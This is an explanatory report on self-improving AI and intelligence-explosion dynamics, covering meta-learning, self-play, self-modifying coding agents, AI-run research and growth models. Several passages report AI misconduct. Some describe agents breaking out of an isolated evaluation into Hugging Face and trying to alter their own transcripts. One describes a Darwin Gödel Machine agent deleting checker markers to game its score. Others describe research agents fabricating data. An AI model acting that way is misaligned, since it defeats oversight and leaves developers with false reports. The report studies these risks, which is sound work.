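# Positive feedback loops in AI development: self-improvement and goal drift

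## What is a positive feedback loop in AI development?

A positive feedback loop is a process whose output feeds back into it and increases the next output. In AI development, the output is a more capable AI system. Companies use that system for research, which produces a still more capable system that takes on a larger share of the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, AI systems at these companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The loop attracts interest partly because it might compress years of progress into months, and partly because a system that helps to train its successor can influence what the successor pursues as well as what it can do.

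### Strength and speed

Engineers call it feedback when two connected systems influence each other, which is roughly how a control-theory textbook from Caltech defines it. A common example is a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, an amplifier boosts it, the loudspeaker plays it, and part of the sound returns to the microphone.

What happens next depends on how much of the sound returns on each pass. If someone claps once and the sound returns at half its previous strength each time, the room soon falls silent. If it returns at the same strength, its volume stays constant. If it returns at 1.1 times its previous strength, it grows into a howl, reaching 2.6 times its original strength after ten passes and 117 times after fifty.

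All of these are positive feedback, because in each the returning sound adds to the original. They differ in loop strength, which is how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop. Positive feedback doesn't always grow without limit. A loop with a strength of 0.9 amplifies a steady sound tenfold and no further. Even the howl stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches its maximum power. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a sound engineer turns the volume down whenever it rises. Most real systems contain both kinds, and their behaviour depends on which is stronger at the time.

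The speed of the loop also matters. Sound covers 3.4 metres in about a hundredth of a second, so fifty passes take half a second, which is too short for anyone to turn down the volume. A loop of the same strength that took a year per pass would leave fifty years to react. In AI development, the corresponding quantity is the generation time, the time needed to get from one system to its improved successor.

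The microphone's numbers do not carry over directly to AI, which was already improving quickly when people did nearly all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Its many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's question is whether automating research and development (R&D) would make the pace itself pick up. The loop strength at which that happens depends on how the growth equations are set up.

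### How developers make a model, and what its goals are

The leading AI systems are large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Two well-known models in the Llama family had 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct continuation more likely. The explainer *Understanding AI* likens this to compressing large chunks of internet text into knobs, which represent the weights.

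A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to do what users ask. In instruction tuning, the Belfer Center explains, the model trains on many examples of tasks with correct responses. Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks whether code works, or another language model.

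An AI agent is a model that acts in steps. Software carries out the commands in the model's output, such as running a test or searching a file, and returns the results to the model as text. The model then chooses its next step.

Developers choose the examples and graders used to train a model, and training leaves tendencies in its weights that nobody wrote in line by line. Saying that a model has a goal therefore mainly means that its actions tend toward the same result across many situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones with obstacles. It does not require the model to have feelings or consciousness. Some writers use the word more strictly. Keep the Future Human distinguishes a system that regularly acts as people want from one that genuinely cares about what they want, and compares the first to an employee who follows every order without any commitment to the organisation. The behavioural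 sense is enough for most purposes here, but the stricter one still matters in practice because two models can behave alike in every test a developer thought of and then behave differently in a situation nobody tested.

Some goals last only as long as a task. If a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass, the agent has nothing left to pursue once the test passes. Training can also leave a more durable tendency that the agent brings to every task, such as getting a high score by any available means. An agent with that tendency might delete the test. Misalignment is a mismatch like this between what a system pursues and what its developers intend. Goal drift is a change away from the goals a system was given or first had, either during one long task or over several generations of models. It is easy to confuse with "model drift", a standard machine learning term for performance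 that changes because conditions in the world have changed, as the Belfer Center's glossary explains. Model drift can occur while a model's goals stay the same.

### The loops

The fastest loop runs through software. Chan and colleagues' definition of software includes the data, algorithms, code and working processes that go into AI research, and AI has contributed to most of these. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation at the core of neural networks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more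 than he could have built himself.

Better software also enlarges the workforce that produces it. If a new method halves the computing power a system needs for a given task, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the system to do research. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The loop is quick because a company can put an improved system back to work almost at once, without building a factory. Large training runs, which can take three months or more, slow the loop, but developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again.

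Hardware forms a second loop. AI helps design or manufacture chips, and better or cheaper chips then train and run better AI. Chip designers have long used software that runs on the previous generation of chips, which is an older version of this loop. Each cycle usually takes years, because new chips need factories, and data centres need buildings and power. Chan and colleagues exclude hardware for that reason and focus on what software could do alone.

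Money creates another feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue, or at least investors who expect revenue, and the money buys computing power for training the next system. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US economic output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. That figure measures spending and doesn't separate what AI has earned from what investors have supplied in the expectation of future revenue. The difference matters because investors could lose confidence and cut off the loop while the technology was still improving. A company can rent existing computing power fairly quickly, but if it needs a new data centre, the loop slows to the pace of building hardware.

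A model's goals can also feed back into later models. AI researchers already use language models at massive scale to filter training data, help with safety training and grade solutions, a practice that Toner and colleagues describe as "LLM-as-a-judge". If a judge gives slightly higher grades to answers that flatter the user, a model trained on those grades will probably pick up some of that bias, and the developers may then make this model the next judge. Over the generations, the bias might shrink because people or good data counteract it, or it might stay the same or grow. Even if it stays the same, each generation can add a small error of its own, and errors that never fade accumulate. This loop runs once per generation, so anything that speeds up the software loop speeds up this one too. The AI Security Institute makes the related point that each generation has more influence on its successor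 as AI systems take on more of the work.

### From Good's argument to "recursive self-improvement"

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described this feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he was already worried about its goals. In the best-known line of the passage, he wrote that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it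 is "docile enough" to explain how people can keep control of it. Quotations often omit that condition.

The argument has a gap between its second step and its conclusion. Good's definition guarantees only one improvement, from the first ultraintelligent machine to a better one. An explosion requires the process to repeat, which Ord notes is implicit in Good's text. It also requires better designers to keep finding better designs at an undiminished rate, which Good did not argue for. Suppose the first machine finds a design 10 percent better than itself, its successor finds a further 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the series never gets more than about 21 percent beyond its starting point. Good ideas may become harder to find as the machines become better at finding them, and the argument does not show which effect is stronger.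 *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later restatement by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, makes the premise explicit: having made themselves smarter, the machines "would spot still further opportunities for improvement". That may be true, but it depends on how hard AI research is, which only evidence about that research can settle.

Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. People now use it for different things. The AI Security Institute notes that the term often means full automation, with no human intervention. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, a news article for Axios, Scribner (2026) also defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Ord uses it for cases ranging from those where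 people still do almost all the work to those where AI does all of it, including loops whose gains quickly fade. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) is about companies automating large fractions of their research and engineering, but well short of all of it.

So people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. In Scribner's report, an OpenAI employee said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, though the AI systems were running those experiments as people directed. This counts as RSI under Ord's definition but falls just short under Scribner's.

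This report uses the term in Ord's broad sense, and uses "full automation" for the case where no person is needed. "AI R&D automation" means AI systems doing any share, however small, of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see it as a mundane advance, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. It does not imply infinite growth, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that.

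### Abilities that outrun oversight, and aims that move

A loop can destabilise AI development even if every system in it does exactly what its developers intend, because abilities may grow faster than people can deal with them. Toner and colleagues point out that faster progress gives researchers, executives and legislators less time to notice a new capability and respond to it, and may widen the gap between the systems inside a company and those that outsiders can examine. AI will also speed up some of the responses, but not all of them equally. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but factories have to make a vaccine and health workers have to give it to people one at a time.

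The other danger is that AI systems' goals drift without anyone correcting them, which can happen even if the loop is slow. As AI systems take over more of the research, people read less of it and may lose the skill to judge it. Toner and colleagues expect humans to have fewer outputs they can follow and less time to review them, while competition pushes companies to automate anyway. An unwanted goal could arise by accident in training, or someone could plant it. Ord raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later systems.

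No one has reported a case of that kind, but AI agents have already tried to tamper with the kind of records people would need to detect one. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, each told to work on a cybersecurity evaluation in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to alter their own transcripts. They were being tested rather than training a successor, but a company that lets agents do that training will depend on the same sort of transcripts to find out what they did.

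## How can AI systems improve themselves?

People use "self-improvement" for anything from a chatbot correcting its own draft to a system training its replacement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and how closed the loop is. A system can improve its behaviour in use, its weights, the evaluator that defines what counts as better, or the research process. In some systems, a person reviews every change. More often, a program or another model scores the changes and people audit the results. In a closed loop, the system produces, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

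The survey also separates bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator such as a set of tests, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system can also change the evaluator or the process that improves it. Nearly all the papers are about the bounded kind, though the names they use often suggest more. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found 114 studies that mentioned recursive self-improvement and had run and tested an improvement loop. Of these, 90 used the phrase for their own system. That may be fair in Ord's broad sense, but the phrase doesn't specify who built the evaluator or whether the system can change it.

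### Learning to learn

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to suit one task or one body of data. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, adds an outer loop that adjusts how the model learns. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a classic version designed to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps.

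Write θ for the starting weights and L_i(θ) for the loss on task i, a number that is higher the worse the model does. The gradient ∇L_i(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The inner loop takes one such step on each task, with α setting its size:

θ′_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

The outer loop adds up the losses after that step and moves the starting weights to reduce the total, with β setting the size of the move:

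θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ′_i)

The outer loop changes the starting weights, θ, using the sum of the losses computed with the weights after learning, θ′_i. It therefore favours weights from which the model learns well over weights that already perform well. Finn and colleagues compute the outer loss on new examples of each task, so memorising the examples used for learning doesn't help.

Suppose a model has a single weight and two tasks. Task A has loss θ², so its ideal weight is 0. Task B has loss 4(θ − 10)², so its ideal weight is 10. With α = 0.1, one inner step covers a fifth of the distance to A's ideal weight and four fifths of the distance to B's. If the model could do no further learning, the best compromise would be a weight of 8. From there, one step on A leads to 6.4 and one step on B leads to 9.6, for a total loss of 41.6. The gradient of that total with respect to the starting weight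 is 9.6, so with β = 0.1 the outer loop moves the starting weight to 7.04, and the total loss after learning falls to 33.1. With more outer steps, the starting weight settles at 2 and the total loss at 12.8. Starting at 2 gives a high loss on B before any learning, but the model learns B quickly enough that one inner step removes most of that loss.

At 2, the outer loop can do nothing more. Finn and colleagues mention that it could also learn the step size α. In this example, a starting weight of 0 and α = 0.125 would let the model solve both tasks perfectly after one step. Letting the outer loop adjust α makes a lower loss possible, but the loss can't fall below zero, and the tasks are still the two that a person chose. The model learns A and B faster but is no better at designing outer loops. Faster learning doesn't lead to endless improvement because the gains from each round go into the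 inner loop, and none of them reach the process that produces the gains.

MAML also leaves the learning rule unchanged, since every inner step is an ordinary gradient step. In reinforcement learning, human experts normally write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes in its weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a machine found such a rule using only toy environments, and that the rule carried over to Atari video games with some success. A much larger version appeared in *Nature* five years later. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network, the meta-network, replaced the hand-written rule. It began with random settings, so the rule was random at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learned using this one network. The outer loop measured how well the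 agents did, calculated which change to the meta-network would have made them do better, and applied it.

The agents also made extra predictions with no predefined meaning. The meta-network learned to use them, and some turned out to signal that a large reward was coming. A rule learned on 57 Atari games matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and it could train agents in games not used to discover it. Adding more varied environments to the discovery process made the rule stronger.

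This goes further than MAML because the machine improved the learning rule itself. But success was still measured by scores in games that people had picked, and the loop didn't close, because the finished rule trains agents that play games and do no research into learning rules. If the researchers used the new rule to build a better discovery process, that would close the loop, though people would be carrying out the last step.

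### Training on one's own outputs

A language model can criticise and revise its own answer without any change to its weights. However, Chen and colleagues point to an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make a right answer wrong. Another experiment in their survey put models from three companies through ten rounds of self-criticism. The amount of new information fell by 55 percent as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to start them producing new information again.

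A model can make lasting improvements to itself by training on its own successful reasoning. In the simplest method, the model writes out its reasoning for many problems, a program keeps the attempts whose answers match an external answer key, and the model trains on those before repeating the process. Because the program checks only the final answer, it also keeps attempts that reached the right answer by a lucky guess, and the model then trains on bad reasoning.

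In self-play, the model supplies its own opponent or its own problems. Programs reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Board games suit the method because the rules determine who won, and because an opponent that improves at the same pace is always at about the right level. R-Zero, one of the systems in the survey, applies the idea to language models. One copy of a model, the Challenger, learns to pose problems at the limit of what another copy, the Solver, can solve, and both start with no human-written tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, such methods work remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving. Elsewhere they are unstable, and even with a reliable reward, the Challenger can settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, which leaves the Solver little new to learn.

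In self-reward, a model answers a question, grades its own answers and trains on the grades, with no outside check. Both its answers and its grading can improve from one round to the next. This is closer to a closed loop, but the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, so the two tend to share errors. Chen and colleagues describe one study in which rewards tied to the model's confidence mostly reinforced the mistakes it was surest of. The model did not have to game the reward for this to happen.

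Self-distillation trains a model to answer without a hint as it would have answered with one, such as a worked solution to a maths problem. The model attempts the problem without seeing the solution, while a second copy with the same weights reads the solution and gives its own probabilities for each next word. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. The method needs no stronger model to act as teacher, and it gives feedback on every word, where ordinary reinforcement learning might give one grade for the whole answer. Chen and colleagues counted 56 papers on the method, which had hardly been studied before 2026.

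Self-distillation is usually less self-contained than its name suggests, because the model needs a hint from an outside source. A textbook solution or the error message from a failed program, for example, gives the model information it didn't have. The method can also teach the wrong thing. A model that has seen the solution tends to write shorter, more direct text, and one analysis found that much of the training signal went into copying that style. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-distillation passes on bias as efficiently as ability.

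It's also unclear how much of what these methods produce is new. Some researchers think they mainly bring out abilities that the model picked up in pretraining but seldom used. If so, the loop would stop producing gains once the model used those abilities regularly. Go is a counterexample, since self-play took the program far beyond anything people could have taught it. But the rules of Go determine exactly who won, and the program can play as many games as its computing power allows. Progress in other subjects probably depends on how closely they can match those conditions.

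### Agents that rewrite their own code

The instructions, tools and code around an agent's model are all text, so an agent that can program can in principle edit them. The idea is much older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites.

The machine begins with an ordinary program for its task, which need not be a good one, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also contains a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility function. In the standard version, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment, t, to the end of its life, T:

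u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than keeping the current program. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches.

A machine that leaves its program as it is keeps searching and might find something better later, so a proof that switching now has higher utility also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the utility function, and that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The machine can also speed up its own proof search, which makes its loop far more closed than MAML's. It evaluates every rewrite with its existing utility function, and can change that function only if the change has higher utility under the existing one.

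The proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must miss some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power. A more ordinary obstacle is that nobody can write down suitable axioms for a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which might help an agent built on one model and confuse an agent built on another. The tool's effect depends on how the model was trained, and there is no practical way to deduce it in advance.

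The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its code instead of proving that they help. It keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on ten coding tasks, and on larger sets if it does well enough. The copy joins the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system may pick it as a parent later, just as biological evolution can build on a trait that was of no use at first.

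After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, up from 20 percent. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems in existing software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment, stayed the same, so all the gain came from the surrounding software. Some of the new features were mundane. The first agent could only replace a whole file at a time, but later agents could replace a particular piece of text. Others made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best.

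When Zhang and colleagues always used the original agent to make the changes, improvement slowed after the early rounds, which suggests that better agents were better at improving agents, at least to some extent. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, one bad change could hold back everything after it. The improvements also carried over to another model and another benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench reached 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered, though evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

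This loop feeds back into itself only partly, because the system could not retrain its model or change how it picked parents and kept its archive. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent's score on coding tasks reflects its ability to improve agents. That is plausible, since improving an agent means editing code, but an agent is given the problem in a benchmark task, while a good improver has to work out which problem is worth solving. It is also unclear from the experiment how the loop would perform over many more rounds. One run took about two weeks, and a better model might have made some of the features it developed unnecessary.

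In a further experiment, the system clearly gamed the measure used to score it. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. Their software put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, and a checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. The best possible score was 2. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, after its ancestors had tried fixes such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. Another reached 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker then had nothing to find, although the fault remained.

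Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the agents could see that code. A comment in the offending code described the change as a switch to a "structured format". A hurried reviewer might have taken this for routine tidying, and it may have begun that way. The loop would have rewarded the change either way, because a high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent. This is a small example of how a loop can spread behaviour nobody asked for, even when no agent in it has a hidden plan. The researchers caught it by reading the code, which is feasible for two modifications but would be much harder if there were thousands.

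Later systems have removed some of the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, since an agent that codes well may not produce good descendants. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolves the evaluators together with the agents, which puts it near the open-ended end of Chen and colleagues' scale. Changing the evaluators makes sense because agents eventually outgrow or game any fixed test, but it also means that a rising score no longer proves that anything has improved.

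### AI systems that do AI research

The systems described so far improve themselves directly, but an AI system can also improve the tools and methods that its developers use to build the next one. Most of the software loop works this way in practice. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) built the best-known early example, AlphaEvolve, at Google DeepMind. A user gives it a working program, marks the parts that it may change, and supplies an evaluation function that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database and gives them, with their scores, to language models, which suggest edits. The evaluation function scores the edited versions, and they go into the database. AlphaEvolve often starts with tests that need little compute and runs the more demanding ones only on versions that look promising.

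In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and beat it in about a fifth of cases. Its results inside Google are the important ones for the feedback loop. Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling work recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) in the Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

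AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped to train the kind of model that it depends on. Novikov and colleagues also found that it works better with stronger models, so each side of the loop helps the other. This gain was small, though, because one percent of a three-month training run is less than a day. The two figures also imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. A strong loop needs many such improvements across the whole of AI development. Engineers have since applied the method to more of this work. At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production code, achieved in hours instead of weeks. Chen and colleagues describe a system that discovers new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models, much as Oh and colleagues' system did for game-playing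 agents.

AlphaEvolve searches for solutions that score highly, but a person has to define what the score measures, which can be a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the results. People therefore spend some of the time that automated search saves on specifying the problem.

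Other systems carry out whole research projects. The AI Scientist, from 2024, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote machine learning papers for about $15 each. Chan and colleagues note that a paper from an automated pipeline later passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. In 2026, a system called A-Evolve-Training ran the entire post-training process (all training after pretraining) of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs, evaluated the results and selected which changes to keep. After four rounds, it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

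Partway through, the system's internal measure of progress stopped working. New versions kept setting records on it, but their scores on the external target stayed flat. A-Evolve-Training detected this and began to treat a high score on the internal measure as evidence against a version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an agent broke the measure and got the points. This is only one case, and A-Evolve-Training could correct itself only because it had an external score to compare with. People had also set its objective and the range of changes it could try. Still, Chen and colleagues call it the published system closest to a closed loop.

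AI systems that carry out whole research projects can go wrong in more ways, some of which are hard to see in the finished paper. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers level with the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers who also looked at the code and data were less impressed. Another test gave seven models research tasks where the only honest response was to admit failure. The models acted dishonestly in 34.2 percent of cases, and when data were missing, all seven made some up, though some disclosed it. Chan and colleagues note that newer systems still sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A self-improvement loop built on such research might appear to speed up while a growing share of its results were false.

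### Why the evaluator sets the limit

Chen and colleagues found that every type of system they surveyed could improve itself only as far as its evaluator was reliable. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, because they never accept a false proof. Tests and benchmarks, which are dependable but incomplete, come second, followed by models acting as judges and then a model's confidence in its own answer. The strongest examples of self-improvement rely on the top two kinds. Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law, but it fits the cases above well, from Go to the self-rewarding models.

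It also explains much of why open-ended self-improvement has stayed bounded so far. A loop that relies entirely on its own outputs and judgement tends to degrade, so it needs a continuing supply of outside information, such as test results, new data or human decisions. No one knows how little would be enough. Computing power may set a further limit, because many of the checks are experiments that take time and money. Bounded loops could still be powerful. AI research is unusually easy to evaluate, since researchers can test whether code runs and whether a new training method lowers the loss. A company could automate much of this research against fixed measures, with people choosing the goals. Chen and colleagues say that the theoretical limits they review do not rule this out.

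People still do much of the work of choosing what to research, which Chen and colleagues divide into two parts. The first is judging whether a proposed line of research is sound, which researchers can test. In one benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. AI systems may be catching up, since Chan and colleagues cite work in which they predicted better than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. The second part is deciding what to ask and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. Chen and colleagues found no benchmark for this. They could also see only what companies had published, so a company might already have an internal system that is better at it than their survey suggests.

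## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

AI systems can already help improve other AI systems, but no published experiment has run long enough to settle whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next. Economists have spent decades on the same question about human research, which also builds on its own results, and most models of the AI loop adapt their equations. These equations are simple enough to work through by hand, but the right numbers to put into them are much harder to find.

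### The basic growth equation

Let A be a number that measures how good AI technology is, and let t be time. Then dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. In the simplest feedback loop, that speed depends only on A:

dA/dt = k·A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p sets how strongly the present level of technology affects the speed of progress.

If p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so A rises by a larger percentage each year. The growth rate is (dA/dt)/A = k·A^(p−1), and each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

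| p | Type of growth | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 2 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 |
| 1.2 | Infinite at a finite date | 0.87 |
| 2 | Infinite at a finite date | 0.5 |

If the exponent p is above 1, A grows to infinity in a finite time, which is called singular growth. With p = 2, if the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. These times add up to a year, so A passes every finite value before the year ends. In general, if A starts at A₀, it reaches infinity at the time A₀^(1−p) / (k·(p−1)).

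No real technology will get that far, but the equation might still describe part of the process well. Exponential growth is a good model of a young population even though every population eventually levels off, and Ord makes the same case for singular growth. If the plateau is many orders of magnitude away, the curve could fit only briefly and still cover a huge range of abilities.

Moving just past the threshold of p = 1 also makes little difference at first. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, a loop with p = 1.01 is growing about 7 percent faster than at the start and a loop with p = 0.99 about 7 percent slower, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart. In practice, the outcome depends on how far p is from 1 and how long it stays there.

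### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The basic equation gives no reason for p to have one value or another. The economist Charles Jones provided one in a 1995 model of innovation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, and L is the amount of research labour. As a rough guide to how A has grown, Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

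The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in one another's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.62 if λ = 0.7. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, L^λ / A^β. If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls to 71 percent of its earlier value once A has doubled.

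If a fixed number of people do all the research, L is constant, p is 1 − β, and any β above zero makes progress fade. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the usual pattern, from agriculture to semiconductors, and that it also appears in studies of software and AI algorithms. Those fields kept up steady growth only by employing more and more researchers.

Comparing the growth rates of L and A gives a measure of the balance between the two exponents. For the growth rate L^λ / A^β to stay constant, the numerator and denominator must grow at the same rate, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. A then grows λ/β times as fast as L, and this ratio is called the returns to research effort, r. With r = 1.4, a workforce that grows by 10 percent a year sustains growth in algorithmic efficiency of about 14 percent a year.

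### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let K be a fixed amount of computing power for running AI researchers. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so:

L = K·A

Putting this into the Jones model gives:

dA/dt = K^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the basic growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, which means that λ is greater than β, or r is greater than 1. Each doubling of A makes the workforce twice as large, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but it also makes further percentage gains 2^β times harder. The loop speeds up if the first effect is larger. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, but their values are otherwise different.)

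If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.4 and p = 1.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take about 5.8 years, by which time the growth rate has quadrupled. All the remaining doublings fit into the next 1.9 years, so the model diverges after about 7.7 years.

With λ = 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, so the first ten doublings take 13.9 years. Progress fades in the sense that its percentage rate falls, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold over that period.

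A fading loop could also start at a much higher speed, because automation might suddenly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company could use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. They take the roughly ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day, divide by the half a million tokens that models typically produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, and allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

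Suppose the jump were only a hundredfold, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 as before. Progress would immediately become 6.3 times faster. Its pace would then halve with each thousandfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency would have to rise a hundred-millionfold before the pace returned to its original level. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or some physical limit, would probably hold back progress long before then. Still, progress can stay very fast for a long time when r is below 1, even though it can't accelerate forever.

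All of this assumes that labour grows in proportion to A. That would be nearly true by definition if A measured how efficiently a model runs. Here A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, so a higher A gives them a more capable model but not necessarily more copies of it. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, and admit that this is questionable.

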